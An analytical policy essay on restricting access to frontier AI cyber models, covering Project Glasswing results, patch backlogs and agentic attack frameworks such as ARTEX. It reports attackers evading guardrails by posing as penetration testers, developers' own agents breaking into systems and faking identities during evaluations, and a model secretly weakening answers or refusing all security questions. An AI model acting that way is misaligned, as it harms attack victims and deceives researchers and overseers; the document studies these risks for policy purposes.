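Suppose a developer is ready to give a model to defenders on 1 March, and a Chinese developer will publish the weights of an equally capable model on 1 July. Without a review, the defenders have a head start of 122 days. A full 30-day review delays their access until 31 March and cuts the head start to 92 days. If the Chinese model comes out on 1 October instead, the review cuts the head start from 214 days to 184. The longest review under the proposed American AI Security Act, 60 days, would remove 49% of the head start in the first case and 28% in the second.

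This calculation assumes that the Chinese developer's schedule doesn't depend on the American release. If the Chinese developer needs the American model's answers to train its own, a later release could delay both models, and defenders would lose less. The government could also use the 30 days to find and report flaws itself.

Whether the review slows attackers depends on what the developer would otherwise have done. If the developer planned to release the model only to vetted partners in March, most attackers would not have had access that month anyway. The review hinders attackers more if the model was about to become public, or if the testers find a weakness in its safeguards that the developer then fixes.

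### Outsiders who reached Mythos

Anthropic's first list of approved users for Mythos Preview seems to have failed to keep others out on the day it took effect. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small group on a private Discord channel got in that day by guessing the model's web address. According to Fortune (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. To guess the address, the group used information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had stolen from Mercor, an AI training startup.

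Bloomberg reported two weeks after the launch that the group still had access. Punto Informatico's *Anche la Cina ha avuto accesso a Mythos di Anthropic?*, an Italian article from June, says Anthropic cut the group off after those two weeks.

In April, Anthropic told CBS News only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, and that it had not detected any breach beyond that environment or any compromise of its own systems (CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). The details about the group come from Bloomberg, which also reported that the group hadn't used the model for cyberattacks.

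Even so, the episode is a bad sign for access lists. The group apparently didn't need to get past Anthropic's vetting, because one of its members already had access through a contractor. A foreign intelligence service could look for a similar contractor and would have more reason to keep quiet about it. Still, the model reportedly ran on a computer the group didn't control, so Anthropic could end the access once it knew. There is no public evidence that anyone has stolen Mythos's weights.

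The suspicion of Chinese access, which may have contributed to the June order, is much less well established because Albergotti got it from a single unnamed source.

One possible explanation is that the access came through an approved partner, without a break-in. Tom's Hardware identifies the South Korean carrier that worried American officials as SK Telecom, an approved Mythos partner. SK Telecom had seven employees in China and about $1.9 million in revenue there in 2024, but its parent, SK Group, has large Chinese interests. The carrier denied any China connections, according to The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*. If this was the access that officials had in mind, they objected to Anthropic's choice of partner, not its security.

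Attackers can also get around sign-up checks by stealing a legitimate customer's API key. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that Amazon's decoy servers recorded a campaign in October and November in which attackers stole keys to AI services and used them to pay for a model that searched for more keys.

### Cheap models in attack software

On 30 November, CISA warned that hackers were using agentic offensive frameworks, programs that let AI agents carry out stages of an intrusion. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) names ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI. The agency had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations.

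According to CISA, the frameworks let attackers work faster and hit more organisations, but don't change their methods or the flaws they target. That matches what the NCSC found in Britain, and suggests that many victims had weaknesses they could have fixed without Mythos.

ARTEX is the best documented of the five. A developer calling himself Autumn-27 published it on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026, and the FBI has traced attacks using it back to at least August. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so the user connects it to an outside model, which can be Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok or Kimi, and types in an objective. Some intruders using it went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

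Most of the attacker-controlled copies of ARTEX that the FBI examined used Chinese models, mainly DeepSeek's Flash family. The FBI's explanation, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, was that these models were capable enough, fairly cheap, and showed no "observable guardrails" when the attacker described the job as penetration testing (an authorised test of a system's security). A US order restricting access to Mythos or Astra would leave these attackers with the same tools.

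The government also cannot recall the software. Autumn-27 took ARTEX down on 8 October after reports of abuse, but others had already copied it, and a commercial version is on sale. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet.

Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues that this gives small organisations more reason to worry. Skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets, and everyone else mostly faced crude automated scans. An agent can closely examine even a small organisation's old web pages and forgotten servers (Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026)). For that kind of work, a cheap model that can run continuously may be more useful than a more capable one that costs 70 times as much.

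### What CISA's alert leaves uncounted

CISA did not publish the number of incidents or name the agencies affected. A spokesperson declined to give a figure for federal agencies, according to *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026). The alert also doesn't identify the models used in the attacks, so it can't show whether any attacker used a frontier model. And it doesn't estimate how many of the victims ordinary hackers would have hacked anyway.

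Greig lists breaches that the departments of Defense, Treasury, Justice and others disclosed in the same weeks, but CISA hasn't said which of them, if any, involved these frameworks. Incident-response firms told Reuters they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier, though some of that rise may have other causes.

Victims are hard to count even in the better-known ARTEX campaigns. In October, attackers compromised ConnectWise's cloud backup service, which many businesses use through their IT suppliers. Infosecurity Magazine reports that this "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customer environments, while NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* describes attempted sign-ins to that many. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that the security company Huntress identified at least 162 that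 the attackers got into, about 7% of the total.

Reports on Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, differ even more. iAfrica says the group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine, while The Vanguard USA says the group breached about 140 targets in 11 days. Both cite the security company CrowdStrike, so one of them has probably confused attacks with successful breaches. The same confusion could easily affect other totals for AI-assisted attacks.

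### What attackers lose without the best models

The best models still matter despite the success of cheap ones, because the gap between them is widest on the hardest work. Kimi K3 was the strongest open-weight model in July, but it scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder.

Kimi K3 did better on "The Last Ones", where it averaged 17 steps, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. So a single figure for the lag in months may hide a large difference between following a chain of known weaknesses through a network and writing a difficult new exploit. A restriction probably delays attackers' access to the second skill for longer.

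Amazon said in November that Chinese hackers had apparently used Cairn, a cheap framework, to discover a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, while breaking into universities in Asia. Greig, who relays the claim, doesn't name the model. If it was an open-weight one, this one report is early evidence that restrictions on frontier models are becoming less effective at limiting vulnerability discovery too.

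Attackers' behaviour also shows that they valued access to frontier models. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to target about 30 organisations. Claude carried out roughly 80% to 90% of the operation. The attackers split the work into small tasks and told Claude it was doing authorised security testing. They could have used a Chinese model that no American company was monitoring, and they presumably chose Claude because it was better.

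Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them over about ten days and warned the organisations affected, although the group had already got into a few. Earlier that year, the company had banned a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In both cases, Anthropic could see the requests and cut off access, which nobody could have done if the attackers had been running DeepSeek on a private server.

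These are only the cases that a provider caught and reported, so they don't show how many it missed. It may have missed the 2026 attack on three South Korean banks. According to iAfrica, a Chinese-speaking attacker combined ARTEX with Claude Code agents and exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. It isn't clear whether Anthropic noticed the attack while it was happening.

A year after the Claude Code campaign, the FBI found that most ARTEX users were using Chinese models. Cheaper, improved alternatives explain part of that change. But the FBI also mentioned the Chinese models' lack of guardrails, which suggests that the guardrails on American models had pushed some attackers towards weaker models. If so, the restrictions have had some effect, but they haven't kept attackers away from AI altogether. An attacker limited to a model from several months ago can still do a lot of damage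 to an organisation that hasn't installed last year's patches.

### Intrusions by developers' own agents

Some of the year's most alarming intrusions involved no malicious customer. For example, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing them.

In another case, Mythos 5 created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub while the British government's AISI was evaluating it in July. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic later called the model's behaviour severe. AISI is such a trustworthy user that any sensible list of approved organisations would include it.

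Limits on customers would not have prevented these incidents. A rule against foreign users might have kept Mythos 5 from AISI, but an American tester could have had the same problem. Developers and testers need to change how they run their experiments. In Johnson's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026), Matt Hartman, a former senior CISA official, argues that companies can monitor what agents do, restrict their permissions and look for unusual behaviour, with some loss of speed and capability.

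Statistics on AI attacks don't always separate attackers who used AI from AI systems that escaped from their developers. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* counts both among its seven incidents between November 2025 and August 2026. Only the attacks by people are evidence of whether vetting customers works.

### Which attackers a restriction slows

Access restrictions probably do the most against criminal groups that are competent and well funded but can't write difficult exploits themselves. With a model like Astra, such a group could attack up-to-date browsers or well-run company networks that it can't break into today. To get the unrestricted version, it would have to pass a background check or steal access without the provider noticing. Until an open-weight model catches up, it may stay with easier targets.

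Less skilled criminals lose little from access restrictions because they were already going after easier targets. ARTEX and a cheap model already let them attack organisations that are slow to patch. They do lose the chance to attack better-defended organisations. They would gain the most when the next open-weight model arrives, since someone else will have built the software to run it.

It is harder to judge how much restrictions would hinder intelligence services. They have their own experts and stocks of exploits, and they can set up a front company or recruit a contractor's employee to get access. But the Claude Code campaign shows that at least one state-backed group wanted a frontier model to do routine work on many targets at once. Losing access would reduce the number of organisations such a group could attack in a week more than it would reduce the group's ability to break into any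 one of them.

Stolen weights would also be more useful to a state than to a gang. Matt Tait, who used to work for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, wrote in response to worries about self-copying models that the most capable ones need machines that are "functionally supercomputers". A thief would need such machines too. A government with large data centres could run the stolen model, and American officials could not cut off its access by closing an account.

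## What do access restrictions cost defenders and researchers?

In 2026, defenders with access to restricted models found far more software flaws than anyone could repair. Keeping other defenders out still does harm, but giving them access helps most when they can fix the flaws they find.

### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

By 22 May, six weeks after the launch of Project Glasswing, its roughly 50 partners had used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

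The partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these were high or critical in severity. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches, about 7% of the flaws found.

That percentage is rough. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the partners' figures came from 33 survey reports and that organisations sorted their findings in different ways. CNA reports that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. But partners with good results may have been more willing to answer the survey, so extrapolating from their figures is risky.

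The open-source results are easier to follow because Anthropic (2026) publishes them on a dashboard. A "candidate" is a suspected flaw that a model has reported but no person has checked. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the May figures for reports and patches.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
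| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidate flaws and confirmed 6,009 of them, or 94.2%. This is a good result for the model, but a confirmed flaw isn't always a useful discovery. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company counts bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainer won't fix. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check.

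Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has followed the project since April and is sceptical of it. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) looked at the flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had graded. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found 217 fixes in Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, compared with 629 on the dashboard. The ledger may omit fixes whose details are still confidential, but Anthropic does not appear to have explained the gap.

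Garrity also cites the ledger's more than 1,600 duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first, but Anthropic defines a duplicate as a bug that matches another of its own findings. His better evidence of harmful delay is the 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

Garrity counted 442 publicly catalogued flaws that Anthropic had found, and attackers had exploited two of them. He takes this as a reason to doubt that the flaws are dangerous. But the programme is supposed to get flaws patched before attackers learn of them, so the low number exploited could also mean that the programme is working.

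### Why repair is slower than discovery

A vulnerability report protects people only after others act on it. In open-source software, according to the security research company SRLabs, the maintainers must accept the report, merge a fix and ship a release, which users must then adopt.

A Linux flaw from October shows how long a fix can take to reach users. An Anthropic researcher reported a bug in the code that opens internet connections, and Claude wrote an exploit that took full control of some servers. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the main Linux developers released the four-line fix in mid-October, but that Ubuntu and Red Hat, which package Linux for many companies, still listed their versions as vulnerable on 31 October. One researcher found about 2.1 million servers reachable through the relevant feature and saw signs that somebody was already looking for vulnerable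 ones, though nobody had yet reported mass exploitation.

Open-source maintainers are often volunteers, and many were struggling before Glasswing began. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) described inboxes full of AI-written reports that lacked details or didn't identify a real error. Anthropic's reports are much better, but even a good report takes time to handle. Several maintainers told the company they were short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down.

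Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic's count of reports rose by about 21 a day and its count of patches by about three. If maintainers kept patching at that rate, they would need nearly four years to deal with the other 4,458 reports, even if Anthropic sent no more. The true backlog is probably smaller, because some reports are wrong, others don't justify a patch, and Anthropic doesn't hear about every fix. Anthropic also removed duplicates from its November count.

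OpenAI has added to the same queue. In mid-October it used an unreleased model to scan Linux and produced 948 working exploits that give an ordinary user full control of a machine, at a cost of about $1.2 million. During the ten days of the scan, other contributors patched just over 100 bugs of that kind. If each of OpenAI's exploits needed its own fix, fixing them all at that pace would take about three months.

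Anthropic doesn't have enough people to check what its models find. By October it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The new service, OSS Scanner, sends unchecked reports to maintainers who ask for them.

In an early test of Anthropic's AI security scans, penetration testers assessed 97 of the high and critical findings. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicates, and one was invalid.

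The results were less impressive for the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer program. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes a single email on 5 November reporting 45 vulnerabilities, 44 of which the scanner had rated low severity, and 23 ordinary bugs. According to VulnCheck's count of the first 34 results, reported by Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, the maintainers decided that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were real but minor, and had yet to assess nine.

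The two results don't necessarily conflict. The penetration testers assessed serious findings from many projects, while curl received mostly low-severity claims about code that experts had already checked repeatedly. But rejecting 19 false claims took the maintainers time they could have spent on other work.

In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning tool for business customers, people used the public model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own software without having to go through a volunteer. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes a way to help volunteers too. The foundation's scans with Mythos 5 produced a separately reviewed draft patch for each critical flaw.

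If another company that owns a lot of code gets access to a model, it will likely fix flaws in that code, but another thousand people scanning the same open-source projects may mostly produce more bug reports.

### Small operators and maintainers

Anthropic's launch partners were mostly large technology companies. Choosing them was a reasonable way to protect many people quickly, because a small hospital benefits when Microsoft fixes Windows. The hospital couldn't have fixed Windows itself, even with full access to Mythos.

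But the hospital also has problems that no software company will fix for it, such as a forgotten server or a badly configured firewall. It might want to use a strong model to investigate a suspicious login or test whether an intruder could reach patient records. Since October, critical infrastructure operators have been able to apply for Anthropic's Defense Access, and the company aims to answer within a few days. An operator with no security staff may not know that the programme exists, or have anyone to run the model if its application is approved.

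The June executive order promised such operators help through CISA. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that the order also called for a federal grant programme for finding flaws with AI. A rural hospital may find such a grant less useful than money for a technician to install updates.

Open-source maintainers can still use Anthropic's public models to search their own source code for flaws. The models may not give them a working exploit, though, and having one can save a lot of time. Help Net Security quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, as saying that a report with a real exploit attached is "basically job done for an engineer", who can verify it right away. A safeguard that blocks exploits can therefore make flaws slower to confirm, even if it lets the model find them.

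OSS Scanner won't reach the projects that most need help. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* says the service is for established, critical projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. That limit is sensible, because more reports wouldn't help a volunteer who is already overwhelmed. But a widely used library with one overworked maintainer is also an attractive target, and scanning wouldn't help it much without someone to write and test patches.

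Companies that pay for support may get patches sooner. IBM and Red Hat have fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in Java libraries, and they adapt each fix for the older versions their customers run. According to Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026), everyone else must wait for a public release. The companies didn't name the libraries, so outsiders can't tell whether the ones they use are awaiting a fix.

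### Independent researchers and academics

An individual with a record of reporting flaws can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access, but not for the Red Team tier, which permits authorised attacks on live systems. A freelancer hired to test a client's network would therefore have to set up a firm to apply for that tier. Anthropic gives qualifying organisations Defense Access while it considers their Red Team applications, which may take a few weeks. Newcomers may increasingly need the better model to build the record required for access to it.

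Academics who want to check a developer's claim about how well a model writes exploits need the same model with the same safeguards turned off. Defense Access accepts university teams that protect systems they own or maintain, so a laboratory that studies models may not qualify.

Anthropic lets outsiders verify part of its record. Before it publishes a flaw, it publishes a hash, a short code computed from a description of the finding. Changing even a word of the description would change the hash, so once the flaw is published, researchers can confirm that Anthropic had written the description by the time it posted the hash. But they can't use the hash to repeat the search or learn how many failed attempts came before the finding.

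Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complains about this lack of detail and flatly rejects the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Mythos did better than the models available in the spring in published tests of exploit writing, but finding flaws is a different skill. Wider research access would make the dispute easier to settle.

Hidden restrictions are worse for research than open ones. On 11 June, Anthropic apologised after it emerged that Claude Fable 5 had secretly given limited responses to users the company suspected of trying to replicate its technology. Homeland Security Newswire also describes criticism that Fable refused all cybersecurity questions and passed them to less capable models.

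A security analyst who gets a refusal can try another tool, but a researcher who unknowingly gets a deliberately weakened answer may publish a false result. For example, she might conclude that Fable is worse than GPT-5.5 at explaining how a program works, when Anthropic had limited her account. The silent limits concerned copying rather than hacking, but a developer could use the same method against either.

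### Foreign staff and allies

The June order on Fable and Mythos affected foreign defenders most, because Anthropic's partners abroad waited longer than approved American organisations to regain access to Mythos.

Americans also depend on software that foreigners maintain. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, lives in Sweden. Under the order as Lutnick first wrote it, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let him use Fable to check curl, which runs on machines all over the United States. A nationality rule can therefore make American systems less secure even if it doesn't restrict any American's access.

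Access restrictions take away some of allied governments' ability to warn their own hospitals and banks. In September, the White House asked developers to stop giving models to Britain's AISI before release, which also put at risk a source of test results that American officials use. Allies that can't rely on access to American models have more reason to build their programmes around open-weight models.

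### How often safeguards block legitimate work

Nobody appears to have published a survey of how often these models refuse legitimate security users. Defenders have complained about high refusal rates, but their complaints don't show what share of requests the models refuse or how much time people lose.

Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 5.5 on simulated attacks is the nearest substitute. ETV Bharat reports that the model succeeded 67.6% of the time with no safeguards and 68% of the time under Red Team Access, so an approved red team lost essentially no capability on these tasks. The test doesn't measure how restrictions affect defensive work, such as a hospital analyst asking about a suspicious file, because every task was an attack from start to finish.

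The developers could produce better figures from their own records by taking a random sample of blocked requests, having outside experts judge how many were legitimate, and publishing separate results for public users and each vetted tier. They would need to protect customers' confidential code, but they wouldn't have to publish any of the requests.

### Does wide access favour defenders?

The argument for wide access is that AI can help defenders more than attackers, but only if many defenders have it. An article in Homeland Security Newswire favours giving these tools to as many defenders as possible, "even if malicious actors also gain access along the way". It cites as precedents open-source software and bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. Both reveal weaknesses, but the article argues that they make everybody safer over time.

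This assumes that defenders patch most flaws, and that users install the patches, before attackers can exploit them. Mozilla met the first condition when it fixed 271 flaws in one release. The second did not hold for the Linux flaw, because two major suppliers were still working on their updates about two weeks after the fix became public.

Defenders also have less time to fix flaws before attackers can exploit them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, puts the median time between a flaw's disclosure and a working attack at 771 days in 2018, and says it has fallen sharply since.

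The usual reply is that an attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to patch all of them. Suppose defenders have patched a fraction f of the flaws in a system, and an attacker independently finds k flaws at random. The chance that at least one of the attacker's flaws still works is

P = 1 − f^k.

| Share of flaws patched | Attacker finds 1 | Attacker finds 10 | Attacker finds 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
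| 90% | 10% | 65% | 99% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 39% |

In this illustrative example, a model that raises the number of flaws an attacker can find from one to 50 makes a 90% patching rate almost worthless. On this view, wide access is safe only if patching is very fast and nearly complete.

The formula is too pessimistic in some ways. Intruders often need more than one flaw. They may need one to get into a machine and another to take control of it, and fixing either would stop the attack. Attackers and defenders who use similar models will also probably find many of the same flaws, so defenders' patches should remove more of the attackers' options than if each side found flaws at random. But this overlap also makes a defender's list of unpatched flaws a fair guide to what an attacker with the same model could find.

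A program can still have flaws after an AI scan finds none. In August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos couldn't find any more in curl. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, says that his company's AI system then produced 29 reports, six of which were officially catalogued as flaws. AISLE sells the system and chose to publicise the case, but its account quotes Stenberg's public posts. An attacker might also find flaws that Mythos missed.

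Defenders can, however, make whole sections of a program unreachable without finding every flaw in them. Anthropic used Claude to look for unnecessary exposure in 25 open-source projects. In OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines, Claude found that strangers could reach about 4,500 lines of experimental code without logging in, even when an administrator had disabled the feature it belonged to.

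The maintainers moved the checks earlier, then changed the code again after Claude found two gaps in their first fix. Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026) reports that the final changes cut the code reachable before login by roughly a fifth. Once users install the new version, attackers who haven't logged in can't exploit any unknown flaws in that fifth.

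Wide access probably favours defenders of browsers and cloud services, where the company that finds a flaw can update most users quickly. It is much more dangerous for old hospital equipment and neglected servers, whose owners may take months to install a patch or never install it. Releasing a model affects both kinds of system, so developers can reduce the danger by giving it to the owners of important software first and allowing time for updates before a general release. The delay has to end before open-weight models reach the same capability.

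### Ways to reduce the cost

Publishing access criteria would take little effort and help applicants at once. A small security firm can see from Anthropic's entry requirements which documents to collect. The government has not published its criteria for trusted partners, but it could say which kinds of organisation qualify, who decides and how long a decision takes without revealing the classified test for models.

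An appeal would be useful only if the rejected applicant learned the reason and a different person reviewed the case within a set time. Developers could tell applicants that a document was missing or that their work fell outside the access tier, but withhold the signals they use to detect fraud, since those details might help criminals improve their applications. Customers who lose access because of a government order need a similar way to appeal to the agency, because the developer can't overrule the order.

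A researcher exemption is harder to design, since anyone can claim to be a researcher. For experienced people, public credit for past discoveries is fairly good evidence that the claim is true. For newcomers, a university could take responsibility for the project and run the model on isolated machines with no real targets. Academics could then reproduce claims about exploit writing without needing permission to attack live systems. Developers would also have to tell these academics about every safeguard that might affect the results.

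Small organisations mostly need people. In March, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI funded $12.5 million in grants to help open-source maintainers handle the large number of reports they receive, according to the Atlantic Council, a think tank. Split equally among the 680 projects to which Anthropic has reported flaws, that would be about $18,000 each, enough for a few months of part-time work at most. Developers that scan other people's software could be required to fund some of the repairs, or to send a tested patch with each serious report.
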